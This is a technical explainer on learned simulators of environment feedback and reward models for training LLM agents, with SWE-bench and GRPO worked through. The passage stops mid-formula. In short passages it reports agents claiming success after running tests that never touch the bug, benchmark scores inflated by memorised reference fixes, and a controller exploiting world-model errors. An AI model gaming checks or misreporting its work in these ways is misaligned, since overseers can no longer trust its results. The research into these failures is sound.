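# Learned transition and reward models as simulators of environment feedback for LLM agents

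## What feedback does an environment give an agent, and why predict it with a model?

A learned simulator of environment feedback is a machine-learning model, or a pair of them, that predicts what a computer system would return to an AI agent. The agent is a large language model (LLM) that works on a task by running commands, editing files or clicking through web pages, and reading what comes back. Normally a real terminal, code repository or website supplies the replies, but developers can also train a language model on records of such exchanges and have it write the replies instead. They use the predictions to train agents and to grade and choose among the agents' attempts. The open question is whether an agent that practises on predicted replies gets better at dealing with real ones.

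Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from the consequences of its actions. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that perform actions, observe the effects and use that feedback to adapt their policy, which is the rule for choosing the next action. The environment is whatever receives the actions and responds to them.

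### One software issue from start to finish

Software repair is a good example because both the environment's replies and the final grade are clearly defined. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) uses a bug in SymPy, a Python library for algebra, as an example of a well-posed task. A user reported that the function `kernS` crashes on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)` because the code uses a variable before giving it a value.

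An agent attempting the fix might begin by searching the repository for `kernS` and opening the file. The terminal returns the code. The agent then writes and runs a short script that repeats the user's call, and the terminal returns an error message, the chain of function calls that led to it, and an exit code of 1, which signals that the program failed. The agent edits the function, runs the script again, gets an algebraic expression instead of the error, and submits its patch, the list of lines it added and removed. The fix counts if the patched code then passes tests that the agent has never seen.

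Each command or edit in this story is an action, and each reply is an observation. Observations arrive after every step and can be hundreds of lines long. A trajectory is the full record of alternating actions and observations. The verdict is the outcome of the hidden tests, a single pass or fail that comes at the end.

### What the agent sees and what it does not

The usual notation treats the environment as a machine with a hidden state. Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, sets it out roughly as follows, for an agent that takes action $a_t$ at step $t$ of a task $g$:

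$$s_{t+1} \sim T(s_t, a_t), \qquad o_{t+1} \sim \mathcal{E}(s_{t+1}), \qquad r = R(s_H, g)$$

The transition function $T$ turns the current state $s_t$ and the action into a new state. The emission function $\mathcal{E}$ produces the observation $o_{t+1}$ that the agent reads. After the last step, $H$, the reward function $R$ turns the final state into a reward $r$. The sign $\sim$ means "drawn from" and allows for chance, since the same command can give different output on two runs. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026), a simulator for software agents, uses the standard reward for software issues, which is $r = 1$ if all required tests pass and $r = 0$ otherwise.

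The state includes everything that affects what happens next, such as file contents, installed library versions, running processes and free disk space. An observation shows only a small part of the state. For example, two repositories can have the same file listing but differ in the one line that causes the bug. The agent therefore has to act to learn more about the state, and has to choose its next action using the history $h_t$ of all actions and observations so far, rather than the latest observation alone.

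A model that predicts observations faces a harder version of the same problem. A real terminal computes its reply from the full state, while the model has only what someone wrote down. The Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, defines such a predictor in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) as a text generator that is, in slightly simplified notation,

$$\hat{o}_{t+1} = f_\theta(c, h_t, a_t)$$

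where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $c$ for a prompt that describes the environment at the start, and the hat marks a prediction. If the prompt omits that the disk is nearly full, and no earlier command has revealed it, the model has no way to foresee that a large installation will fail.

A transition model predicts the next observation, and a reward model outputs $\hat{r}$, a prediction of the verdict on a finished attempt. Together they make a learned simulator. Many papers use "world model" for the transition model or for the pair.

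### Two sets of tests and one benchmark

The tests behind the verdict come from the people who fixed the bug. SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, collects resolved issues from 12 open-source Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. Each issue comes with the change that the developers accepted, which contains both the repaired code (the reference patch) and new tests. OpenAI describes two sets:

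- FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail before the reference patch and pass after it. For the SymPy issue, the test checks that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` equals the expected expression.
- PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after. They catch a patch that cures the reported bug and breaks something else.

The resolve rate is the share of issues for which an agent's final patch passes every test in both sets.

Many of the original issues turned out to be unfair, so OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of them. Three developers reviewed each issue, and a serious objection from any one of them was enough to remove it. They removed 68.3% of the sample, mostly for vague descriptions or tests that could reject valid solutions. OpenAI drew the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified from the rest. In August 2024, the best GPT-4o result was 33.2% of issues resolved. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had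 reached 97.00%, and the *SWE-bench Verified* page of Vals AI, a testing company, lists the benchmark as archived because scores have saturated.

Even the screened set contains bad tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 issues that an earlier model had not solved consistently. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one case the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. The audit implies that about 82 of the 500 issues are extremely difficult or impossible to pass on the description alone. The leading model's score of 97% means that it passes most of these too, which memory of the published fixes would help to explain. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce reference patches or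 details of the issue text from memory, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The recommended replacement is SWE-Bench Pro, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken.

A reward model that learns to predict test results also learns to reject good patches where the tests reject them. When researchers such as Sun and colleagues report resolve rates on SWE-bench Verified, the base model's improvement after training is more informative than the absolute rate, because anything the base model had memorised was already there before training.

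### How an agent learns from feedback

Supervised fine-tuning on filtered trajectories is the simpler of the two common methods. Developers let a capable model attempt many issues, run the tests, and discard the failed attempts. They then train the agent to assign higher probability to each action in the successful attempts, given the history up to that step. Because the test results are used only to filter attempts, the agent learns nothing from the failed ones, and it copies any foolish steps in the successful ones along with the good steps. This method needs issues with working installations, so that attempts can run. Pan, Wang and colleagues, in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, assembled 2,438 such issues, and training on them raised agents' resolve rates by up to 19 percentage points.

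Reinforcement learning with group-relative rewards uses the failures as well. The agent makes several attempts, say $G$ of them, at the same issue, and each gets a reward $r_i$. The training algorithm then scores each attempt against its siblings:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose two of eight attempts pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success scores +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score is zero and the issue contributes nothing in that round. The best-known version of the method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which also clips each update to keep the policy from moving far in one step.

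The method uses a lot of feedback. One pass over SWE-Gym's issues, with eight attempts at each, takes 19,504 attempts. Each starts from a clean copy of a repository and ends with a test run.

### What makes real feedback costly

Reading and editing files requires only a file system and a terminal, which Sun and colleagues together call a sandbox, and the same sandbox works for any repository. Running the project's code also requires the right versions of Python and all the libraries the code depends on. Developers package these in a container, an isolated software installation usually made with Docker. Every repository has its own installation procedure, and some never build, which removes their issues from the training data. The containers that do build take up storage, and every machine that runs attempts needs a copy. Sun and colleagues see this as a particular burden for academic groups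 without industrial infrastructure.

Even the most heavily used benchmark has this problem. The research group Epoch AI leaves 16 of the 500 issues out of its own runs, typically because a test needs network access or library versions clash, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI used 477 issues for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic later got all 500 to run, so the failures can be fixed with enough engineering. But many people have worked on those 500 issues for years, and training requires thousands of new ones.

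Outside software repair the obstacles grow. An agent that does machine-learning engineering may take a single action, training a model, that lasts hours or days. Yang points out that this does more than slow things down. While a reward is on its way, the training algorithm goes on updating the policy, so that when the reward arrives it concerns the choices of an outdated version. Algorithms correct for the mismatch with the ratio

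$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

which compares how likely the current policy $\pi_{\text{new}}$ and the old one $\pi_{\text{old}}$ are to take the action. The ratio can grow or shrink exponentially with the number of updates in between. A few samples then dominate the training, or clipping cuts nearly all of them off and the agent stops learning.

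An agent that practises on a live user account can move money or do other things that nobody can undo, and such actions should not happen during training. Live systems also lack a reset. Group-relative training assumes that all attempts at a task start from the same state. A container satisfies this because every new copy starts in the same state, but a mailbox does not once the first attempt has deleted a message. The argument for predicting feedback with a model is therefore weaker for software repair, which can be restarted from a saved copy, than for domains that cannot.

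### Control over what the agent meets

*Qwen-AgentWorld* gives control, rather than lower cost, as the reason to simulate environments that already exist. Real systems seldom produce the situations that an agent handles badly. A language model that simulates the environment can produce them on request, because its prompt can include instructions to make a service fail occasionally, return results one page at a time so that the agent has to ask for the rest, or carry out only part of a batch of operations.

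A programmer could get some of this without a learned model, by writing code that sits between the agent and a real service and makes one call in ten fail. Keeping the consequences consistent afterwards is harder. One of the Qwen Team's prompts describes a machine with 2 GB of free disk space, on which a large package should download completely and then fail while unpacking. Later commands should show the downloaded file still in the cache and the temporary folder full. The simulator needs only a paragraph of English to set this up, while scripting every such scenario by hand would be slow.

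A simulator can also invent whole worlds. To train search agents, the Qwen Team had its simulator answer queries about fictional settings, such as a 2030 in which 430 people have moved to Mars, with matching population records and news articles. The agent has to learn to search because the facts exist nowhere else, so it cannot answer from memory. It also cannot mistake an invented fact for a real one, which is a danger when a model imitates a search engine for the actual world.

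The relative importance of cost and control depends partly on who is building the simulator. The Qwen Team runs its own fleet of real terminals, phones and desktops, and trained its simulator on more than 10 million trajectories, so a shortage of containers is hardly its main concern, though it may be for a university group. Both still depend on some real execution, because simulators are trained on records of it.

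### From Dyna to language models

The idea is much older than language models. Richard Sutton's 1990 paper *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* described Dyna, a family of programs that learn by trial and error, alternating between the real world and a learned model of it. After each real step, the program updates both its policy and its model of what actions do. It then takes further steps in the model and learns from them as if they were real. Sutton tried this on a navigation task. His 1991 paper *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* already allows for world models that are "probabilistic and ofttimes incorrect".

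In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) went further and removed the real environment from the agent's training. They used a video game in which the player dodges fireballs and scores by staying alive. They recorded 10,000 games of random play, trained one neural network to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and trained another to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player dies in it. The frame prediction serves as the transition model, and the death prediction supplies the reward. A controller with 1,088 parameters then learned to play using only these predictions. In the actual game, it survived for about 1,100 time steps on average, above the 750 needed to solve the task. This worked only after the researchers made the predictions random enough to stop the controller from exploiting their errors.

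When observations are text instead of frames, a language model can predict them by continuing the text, which is what it was trained to do. The simulator therefore starts out with some knowledge of what Python errors and file listings look like. Ha and Schmidhuber's network had to learn its game from scratch and could simulate only that game. *Qwen-AgentWorld* covers seven kinds of environment with one model, including terminals, software repositories, web search and Android phones. This takes a much larger network, with 397 billion parameters in the larger Qwen model compared with about 1.7 million in the network that predicted the game.

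Prediction errors can also do more harm in text than in a game. The controller learned to dodge fireballs although the game simulator could not reliably track the number of monsters. In a code repository, one invented file name or one failing test reported as passing can mislead the agent. SWE-World avoids part of this risk by actually running file operations and predicting only the results of running code.

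### What the predictions are for

The most direct use of these models is to produce training trajectories. The agent interacts with the transition model instead of a container, the reward model selects the attempts that would probably have passed, and those attempts become the fine-tuning data. This makes it possible to train on issues whose containers failed to build.

In reinforcement learning, the predicted verdict $\hat{r}$ replaces $r$ in the group formula. Errors are more dangerous here than in a filter that developers apply once, because each round of training pushes the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates.

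Ranking finished attempts requires less accuracy from the reward model. The agent tries the same issue several times, the model scores each patch, and only the highest-scoring patch is kept. The scores can be inaccurate as long as a working patch ranks first, and a wrong choice makes one answer worse but doesn't change the agent. Pan and colleagues trained verifiers for this purpose on trajectories from SWE-Gym.

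An agent can also predict what a command would return before deciding whether to run it. *Qwen-AgentWorld* explores a version of this in which the same language model learns both to predict and to act. With this kind of lookahead, a bad prediction leads to one poor action, and the agent can use the next real observation to recover unless the action was irreversible.

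## How does a transition model predict the output of a single action?

A transition model writes the environment's reply the way any language model writes text: one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Its input is the prompt $c$, the history $h_t$ and the current action $a_t$. If the reply consists of the tokens $w_1, \dots, w_K$, the model gives it the probability

$$P_\theta(\hat{o}_{t+1} \mid c, h_t, a_t) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P_\theta(w_k \mid c, h_t, a_t, w_1, \dots, w_{k-1})$$

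Each factor is the probability of the next token given the input and the tokens already written, so early tokens constrain later ones. For example, once the model has written that a test failed, it will write a matching error message. Several of the models below write a reasoning trace before the reply, and the agent never receives this trace.

### One command worked through

An example from *Qwen-AgentWorld* shows how much can lie behind a single line of output. The agent enters this command:

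`curl -s localhost:3000 | python3 -m json.tool`

The first half requests a page from a web server on the same machine, at port 3000. The vertical bar, called a pipe, passes the page to a small Python program that tidies up JSON, a common text format for structured data. The server needs Node.js, a program that runs JavaScript, and the machine does not have it. The model's reasoning goes through six steps:

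1. Node.js is missing.
2. The server therefore never started.
3. Nothing is listening on port 3000.
4. `curl` cannot connect, and the option `-s` suppresses its error message.
5. The pipe passes on empty text.
6. The Python program cannot read empty text as JSON and stops with a decoding error.

A real terminal would print something like `Expecting value: line 1 column 1 (char 0)`, with no reference to Node.js or the server. A model that only imitated this command's usual output could easily print formatted JSON instead, and the agent would conclude that its server was running.

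The steps draw on general knowledge and on facts about this particular machine. The model learned how `-s`, pipes and Python's error messages behave from its training text, but it can account for the missing Node.js only if the description or the history includes that fact. If Node.js had been installed and the server had been running, the same command could have returned a page of data. Designers of transition models therefore have to decide what to include in the input and where to store facts that change as the agent works.

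### Real files and simulated execution

In SWE-World, the agent has an editor, a shell and a tool for submitting its patch. A sandbox holds the real files and carries out commands that list a directory, search for a word or change a line. When the agent runs a script or `pytest`, Python's most common test runner, the transition model predicts the output instead.

Sun and colleagues give two reasons for running file operations in a sandbox instead of predicting their output. First, these operations take little computation and always return the same result, so a language model would only add computation. Second, a model might invent files or lines of code. The editor replaces one exact string with another, so a single wrong character in the displayed code could lead the agent to attempt an edit that matches nothing in the file. Using real files also means that the transition model's prompt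 contains the actual code, including every edit the agent has made.

That prompt has six fields:

- an initial analysis of the bug, in 5 to 10 short points
- the text of the issue
- the command to simulate
- the code that the command will run
- the agent's patch so far
- the reference patch

The analysis contains information that a reader could not work out from the issue alone, because GLM-4.6, a general language model from the Chinese company Z.ai, writes it in advance from the developers' discussion, the reference patch, the new tests and the lists of tests that must pass. The transition model therefore has the solution in two forms, neither of which is available to the agent.

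The reference patch makes the prediction much easier because the model can compare two short pieces of code instead of tracing the program through code that may call dozens of functions in other files. According to the prompt, if the agent's patch does the same job as the reference patch, the output should be that of the repaired program. Suppose the agent has edited `kernS`, the SymPy function that used a variable before giving it a value, and now reruns its test script. If both patches set the variable at the top of the function, the script should print an algebraic expression. If the agent sets it in only one branch, the reference patch helps less, because the model has to work out whether the input `(2*x)/(x-1)` reaches that branch. A simulator can also rely too heavily on the reference patch, an error discussed in a later section.

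The model replies with a JSON record containing the program's normal printed output (`stdout`), its error messages (`stderr`), and its exit code. Because the format is fixed, ordinary software can read the record and pass it to the agent as if it came from a terminal. Sun and colleagues give an example from Django, a Python web framework, in which the agent ran a script to reproduce a bug. The simulated output matched the real output almost line by line, including the assertion error and the exit status. The example was hand-picked, but it shows how detailed the model's predictions can be.

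None of the six fields contains the history of the attempt, but the code and the patch describe nearly everything that matters, because every `python` command starts a new process that gets most of its starting state from files. The exceptions are things that persist after a command ends but aren't part of the patch, such as a background server or a library that the agent installed. In the `curl` example, the prompt would omit the earlier failure to start the server.

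The model's output also has no entry for changes to the file system, so the files that a simulated program writes are never created. If a simulated script prints that it saved `results.csv`, that file will be missing from the sandbox and from the agent's next directory listing.

### Everything in the transcript

Qwen-AgentWorld works without a sandbox and writes every reply itself, including directory listings and the contents of source files. For phones, browsers and desktops, it predicts a text description of the screen, such as an accessibility tree (the list of buttons, links and text that screen-reading software uses). This lets a single format serve all seven domains. Each input starts with a system prompt, which contains standing instructions, followed by the history.

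The system prompt has up to five parts. The Qwen Team shows one for a terminal:

- The task description tells the model to predict the exact output of a Linux terminal and gives rules for tracking side effects and formatting text.
- The action space lists what the agent can send. Here that means keystrokes, each with a waiting time in seconds.
- The initial state describes the machine: Ubuntu 22.04.3, Python 3.10.12, Node.js 18.17.1, 16 GB of memory and 41 GB of free disk space.
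- The demonstrations are sample exchanges. In one, the agent starts to download a repository and then sends no keystrokes for three seconds, and the next observation shows the finished download.
- The simulation instruction sets special conditions for this attempt.

For a terminal, only the initial state and the instruction change from one attempt to the next. For software repositories and outside services, the list of actions also changes because the available tools differ. These parts can conflict. In this sample, the instruction is the one about the nearly full disk, but the initial state lists 41 GB free, so the model has to follow the instruction over the initial state.

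After that, the transcript is the model's only memory. A real computer can look up a stored file, but the model has to reconstruct it from earlier text each time it matters. In one attempt, the agent displayed a short file and, several steps later, asked for its size in bytes. In its reasoning, the model counted the characters in the displayed text one by one, including line breaks, and reached the correct total of 53. In another attempt, it simulated nine consecutive calls to Notion, a note-taking service. It repeated the same user identifier in every record and kept each block of text attached to the right page.

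A transition model that reads the full history needs more compute as the transcript grows. The software attempts in the Qwen Team's reinforcement-learning data average 36,734 tokens and about 25 exchanges, while a single reply usually takes a few hundred to a few thousand tokens, so most of the compute goes into reading the history. SWE-World's prompt stays about the same length from step 8 to step 80, apart from the growing patch.

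The transcript also lacks anything that hasn't been displayed yet, so when the agent first opens a source file that the initial state doesn't include, the model has to make up the contents. The Qwen Team calls state the bottleneck for training agents in the simulator, because without a sufficiently detailed initial state, the predictions get worse and the agents improve less.

One remedy is to write the hidden facts into the prompt. To simulate outside services such as databases, the Qwen Team starts from a successful attempt in the real environment and summarises the conditions behind it, such as the database contents, the permissions and the available services. The prompt also includes instructions for individual steps, such as returning an error or withholding a result. For web search, the prompt contains the answer the agent is looking for and an instruction not to reveal it. Search results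 must "tease information without fully answering", so that the agent has to open the pages. This is a deliberate departure from real search results, which often do contain enough information, and is meant to make the agent practise a skill.

### Simplified pages and borrowed examples

*Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao et al., 2025) argues that an agent can learn from an environment that is not fully realistic, provided that the environment's replies are varied, informative and follow causally from the agent's actions. For a shopping page, the model in the paper's system, DreamGym, writes only a clean list of the products and buttons. It leaves out the page's HTML, the code that tells a browser what to display, most of which is irrelevant to buying anything. A short list gives the model fewer tokens to get wrong, and a model with 8 billion parameters was large enough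 to write it.

An agent trained on such lists also needs them when it works with real pages, so those pages must pass through a filter that produces the same kind of list. For WebArena, a benchmark with working copies of sites such as a shop and a forum, the filter is a language model. It reads the user's request, the history and the page, and picks out the 3 to 10 elements that matter most. It also does part of the agent's planning, because it adds a sentence to the list on what should happen next and why.

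DreamGym's model predicts the next page and the reward together. In the notation used so far,

$$(\hat{o}_{t+1}, \hat{r}_{t+1}) = \mathcal{M}(g, h_t, a_t, d_1, \dots, d_k)$$

where $g$ is the task and $d_1, \dots, d_k$ are examples of similar steps from earlier attempts. To find them, software turns the current page and action into a list of numbers, $\phi(o_t, a_t)$, and does the same for every stored step $i$. It then ranks the stored steps by cosine similarity:

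$$\cos(\phi_t, \phi_i) = \frac{\phi_t \cdot \phi_i}{\lVert \phi_t \rVert \, \lVert \phi_i \rVert}$$

The value is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The $k$ highest-ranking steps go into the prompt. If the agent has just searched for a red lamp, these steps might show what the shop returned for a blue one, supplying product names and prices that an 8-billion-parameter model would otherwise have to make up. The collection of stored steps starts with real records and grows with the steps that DreamGym generates during training, so some of the later examples are themselves predictions.

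The reward is 1 at the last step if the agent has completed the task, and 0 otherwise. The model's input includes the task because the model has to judge success, so the task can also affect the pages it generates. A real shop lists the same products whatever the customer has in mind. Chen and colleagues produce the reasoning that DreamGym's model learns from by prompting another language model to plan each new page, including whether it should contain the target product given what the agent did. A sensible search therefore tends to succeed and a vague one to fail. This gives the agent a clear training signal but only approximates how a shop's search engine works.

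Chen and colleagues also tested which inputs matter. They had GPT-4o grade 100 attempts from different versions of the model. Removing the history made the pages less consistent from step to step, while removing the reasoning trace made them less informative and introduced more factual errors. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, agents trained without the retrieved examples succeeded on 59.2% of tasks, compared with 63.9% for the full system. On WebArena the figures were 9.7% and 13.3%, but that test has only 165 tasks, so the difference is six tasks. Agents trained without the reasoning trace did worse, succeeding on 55.8% of tasks on WebShop and 7.3% on WebArena.

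### A prompt and no training

All three of these systems use a model trained specially for the job. Simia, the system described by Li, Inan and colleagues (2025) in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, instead uses OpenAI's general reasoning model o4-mini without further training. In its main test, the agent works in customer service for an airline or a shop and calls functions such as `get_user_details`. The prompt for o4-mini contains the business's rules, the function specifications, the conversation so far and one sample conversation. The same model also plays the customer.

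Under the prompt's procedure for function calls, the model returns an error if the call has the wrong format. Otherwise, it uses a related result from the sample conversation, or makes up a reasonable one if there is none. In an example from Li et al., the agent asks for the record of a user called `nina_cho_7712`, and the sample has no such call. In its reasoning, the model takes what it can from the reservation details already in the conversation and makes up the rest. It returns a complete record with an email address, a street in New York, a date of birth, a credit card and a regular membership.

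An invented birthday usually works as well as a real one, as long as it stays the same for the rest of the conversation. An invented membership level can matter more. If the airline gives gold members a refund that others do not get, listing the customer as "regular" changes which answer is correct. The record may also differ between attempts. Li and colleagues run o4-mini at a temperature of 1, which leaves some of the choice of tokens to chance, so two attempts at the same task can produce different customer records. SWE-World's model runs at a temperature of 0, where it always picks the most probable token, so the same command on the same code should give the same output.

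Simia, the simulator from Li and colleagues, doesn't need the environment's code, which saves a lot of work because nobody has to build a working airline database. Li and colleagues state that it also works without access to the real environment's data, but that claim needs some qualification. In their second test, on office work with documents, calendars and email, the prompt has a field headed "Testbed Data of the task". In the customer-service test, the sample conversation supplies some results of function calls.

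A general model also writes feedback in its own style. When an agent made a calendar entry that clashed with another, the real office environment returned a short, fixed failure message, while the simulated one explained that the meeting overlapped with a lunch break. Li and colleagues found that this explanation helped the agent correct itself and earn the reward. The real system never gives such help, so an agent could come to depend on hints it will not get when deployed.

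### Is training the simulator worth it?

The four designs differ most in where they keep the facts that change during an attempt.

| System | What the model receives | Where the state is | What it returns | Special training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-World (Sun and colleagues) | Issue, analysis, both patches, command, code | Real files | Printed output, errors, exit code | Yes |
| *Qwen-AgentWorld* | System prompt with up to five parts, history | Prompt and transcript | Any observation in text form | Yes |
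| DreamGym (Chen and colleagues) | Task, history, similar past steps | Transcript of simplified pages | Simplified page and reward | Yes |
| Simia (Li and colleagues) | Function specifications, sample conversation, history, sometimes data | Prompt and transcript | Function result or customer's message | No |

Sun and colleagues compared trained and untrained simulators by changing only the source of an agent's execution output and grading its final patches with real tests on SWE-bench Verified. The agent resolved 68.4% of issues with real execution, 60.2% with their trained 72-billion-parameter model, and 59.4% with GLM-4.7, a general model that had only a prompt. The two simulators differ by four issues out of 500, too few to tell which is better. The agent resolved 56.2% with MiniMax-M2.1, another general model, and 55.2% with the trained 32-billion-parameter model.

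On the Qwen Team's own benchmark of prediction quality, training raised the score of a 35-billion-parameter model by 8.7 points and that of a 397-billion-parameter model by 4.0 points. The larger model reached 58.7, barely above the 58.3 of GPT-5.4, a general OpenAI model that was prompted but not trained for the task. Both comparisons suggest that training mainly lets a smaller model predict about as well as a strong general one.

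That can still matter a lot in reinforcement learning, which takes thousands of attempts. Sun and colleagues chose the 32-billion-parameter simulator to train their own agents because it balanced speed and accuracy better, even though it had ranked last in the comparison. For a few hundred attempts, or for an environment with no records to train on, prompting a model is easier.

### What the input settles and what it leaves open

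The model's input fully determines some outputs. If the agent writes three lines to a file and then displays the file, the output must be those three lines. The input also determines the results of simple arithmetic, the error after a command that refers to a deleted file, and the six steps behind the `curl` command. A wrong prediction in these cases is the model's error, which a better model or a longer reasoning trace can correct.

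Other outputs are determined by the input but take too much calculation to predict. Programmers often write `np.random.seed(42)` to make a program's "random" numbers the same on every run, and any computer with the same software will print the same numbers. To predict them, a language model would have to work through the generator's long series of operations on binary numbers in its reasoning. It may remember the first few values for a popular seed like 42, but not the thousandth. In the Qwen Team's example, the model concludes in its reasoning that it can't calculate the values, and its output is correct only in format.

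A file's SHA-256 hash, a string of 64 characters that identifies its contents, poses the same problem. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports that the model gives identical files identical hashes, which is enough for an agent checking whether two copies match. But an agent comparing the hash with one published on a website needs the actual characters, and the simplest way to get them is to run the real command.

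Reasoning cannot recover facts that are missing from the model's input. In software repair, the most serious gap is the contents of an unopened file, since the bug may be in that file. A simulator that makes up the file may also make up the bug, and the agent will then fix a bug that the real repository doesn't have. SWE-World's sandbox prevents this for the project's own code, but it generally lacks the libraries that the code imports. None of the six fields is reserved for library version numbers either, so the model has to rely on what it learned in training about how a library behaves. If a function changed between versions, the model may predict the behavior of the wrong version.

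In another of the Qwen Team's examples, an agent runs a script that converts categories into a very large table of zeros and ones, and the model predicts that the program will run out of memory. The model can estimate the table's size from the dimensions in the code, but whether the table fits depends on how much memory the machine has. The initial state can include that in one line, as it can with free disk space.

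A transition model can guess many unknown values without harm. Process numbers, timestamps and memory addresses change from run to run even on a real computer, and the Qwen Team accepts any plausible value for them when it grades predictions. If an agent stops process 42731 in the simulator, it doesn't matter if the real number would have been 18204.

Errors in predicted timings matter when the task depends on them. Suppose an agent has to make a slow function faster, so it times the function before and after rewriting it. A transition model can predict that the new version should be faster because it avoids a nested loop. But it can't measure whether the gain is 5% or a factor of 50, or whether the processor's cache cancels it out, so the number of seconds it outputs is an estimate, even though it is formatted like a measurement.

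## How does a reward model predict whether the finished work passes?

A reward model predicts from text whether the agent's work will pass the hidden tests, and its accuracy depends heavily on which text it gets. If developers have already fixed the issue, the prompt can include their fix and tests, but for a new issue it can include only the bug report, the repository and the agent's work.

### One token as a score

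The older design treats grading as a question with a one-word answer. Pan and colleagues, who built SWE-Gym, gave a language model the full trajectory and trained it to answer YES if the patch had passed its tests and NO if it had failed. To grade a new attempt, software reads the log-probabilities $\ell_{\text{YES}}$ and $\ell_{\text{NO}}$ that the model assigns to the two words and computes

$$\hat{r} = \frac{\exp(\ell_{\text{YES}})}{\exp(\ell_{\text{YES}}) + \exp(\ell_{\text{NO}})}$$

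If the model gives YES a probability of 0.6 and NO a probability of 0.2, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Grading is fast because the model only reads the trajectory and produces one token. The score can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, which makes it easy to rank several attempts at the same issue.

Pan and colleagues trained this verifier on 1,318 successful attempts and as many failed ones. Their agent resolved 20.6% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per issue, and 29.8% when it made eight attempts and the verifier chose one. At least one of the eight attempts was correct for 37.8% of the issues, so the verifier achieved slightly more than half of the improvement that perfect selection would have given.

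A trajectory contains much besides code, and some of it is misleading. For example, an agent may say that everything works after running a test that never touches the bug. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter verifier of this type and found that features such as the agent's stated thoughts could sway it more than the patch did. They also tried a second agent that writes and runs new tests, but correct and incorrect patches often got the same result on them. Each method alone levelled off at a resolve rate of 42–43%. Combining them reached 51% with 26 attempts per issue, but running the tests requires a working container.

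### A virtual test runner

SWE-World's reward model predicts the test run itself. Its prompt has the same six fields as the transition model's, but the patch is the agent's final one and the code to execute is the hidden tests. Two more fields list the FAIL_TO_PASS and PASS_TO_PASS tests. The prompt doesn't include the agent's transcript, so the agent's remarks about its own success can't affect the verdict.

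The reward model first writes a reasoning trace, which improves its accuracy considerably. It then writes a short report of which tests pass and which fail, and finally a reward, which is 1 only if every listed test passes. For the `kernS` bug in SymPy, the model would have to trace the input `(2*x)/(x-1)` through the patched function, compare the result with the expression in the hidden test, and check whether the edit breaks any older tests.

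Requiring every test to pass makes the task harder. The issues that Sun and colleagues collected from GitHub have on average about 2 tests of the first kind and 42 of the second. If a model predicted each of 44 tests correctly 99% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, all 44 predictions would be right only 0.99⁴⁴ ≈ 64% of the time. The mistakes are not actually independent, since most patches don't affect most older tests, but one missed side effect still makes the verdict wrong.

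A virtual test runner is given the hidden tests, so it can also predict unfair verdicts, such as the rejection of correct repairs that don't use the name `get_annotation`, which appears in the test file. A YES/NO verifier lacks this information because the agent's trajectory doesn't contain the hidden tests.

Sun and colleagues compared the predicted rewards with real test results on attempts at SWE-bench Verified issues. Accuracy is the share of all predictions that were right. Precision is the share of predicted passes that were real passes, and recall is the share of real passes that the model predicted. The last column is calculated from the other three, as shown in the next part.

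| Reward model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Wrong patches it passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-World, 32 billion parameters | 0.754 | 0.779 | 0.770 | 27% |
| SWE-World, 72 billion parameters | 0.770 | 0.780 | 0.807 | 27% |
| GLM-4.7, prompted only | 0.768 | 0.763 | 0.836 | 31% |
| MiniMax-M2.1, prompted only | 0.740 | 0.709 | 0.891 | 44% |

The larger trained model is barely more accurate than GLM-4.7, which had no special training. The models differ more in the kinds of error they make. MiniMax-M2.1 recognises the most correct patches, but it also passes nearly half of the wrong ones. Both trained models are stricter, which is useful in training because a false pass rewards the agent for a patch that doesn't work.

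### What a predicted pass is worth

A precision of 0.779 means that about four out of five predicted passes are correct, but only for a set of attempts like the one in the test. The published figures show what that set was like.

Let $p$ be the share of attempts that were really correct. For the 32-billion-parameter model:

- The model correctly passes $0.770p$ of all attempts and misses $0.230p$.
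- Since 77.9% of its predicted passes are real, it predicts $0.770p / 0.779 = 0.988p$ passes in total. The difference, $0.218p$, consists of wrong patches.
- Its errors therefore add up to $0.230p + 0.218p = 0.448p$. An accuracy of 0.754 means that errors make up 0.246 of all verdicts, so $p = 0.246/0.448 \approx 0.55$.

About 55% of the attempts were correct, so always answering "pass" would have given an accuracy of 0.55. Wrong patches make up 0.451 of all attempts, and wrong patches that the model passed make up $0.218 \times 0.549 \approx 0.12$, so the model passes $0.12/0.451 \approx 27\%$ of wrong patches.

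Now suppose that a weaker agent submits the patches and that the model's two error rates stay the same. The share of predicted passes that are real is then

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{predicted pass}) = \frac{0.770\,p}{0.770\,p + 0.266\,(1-p)}$$

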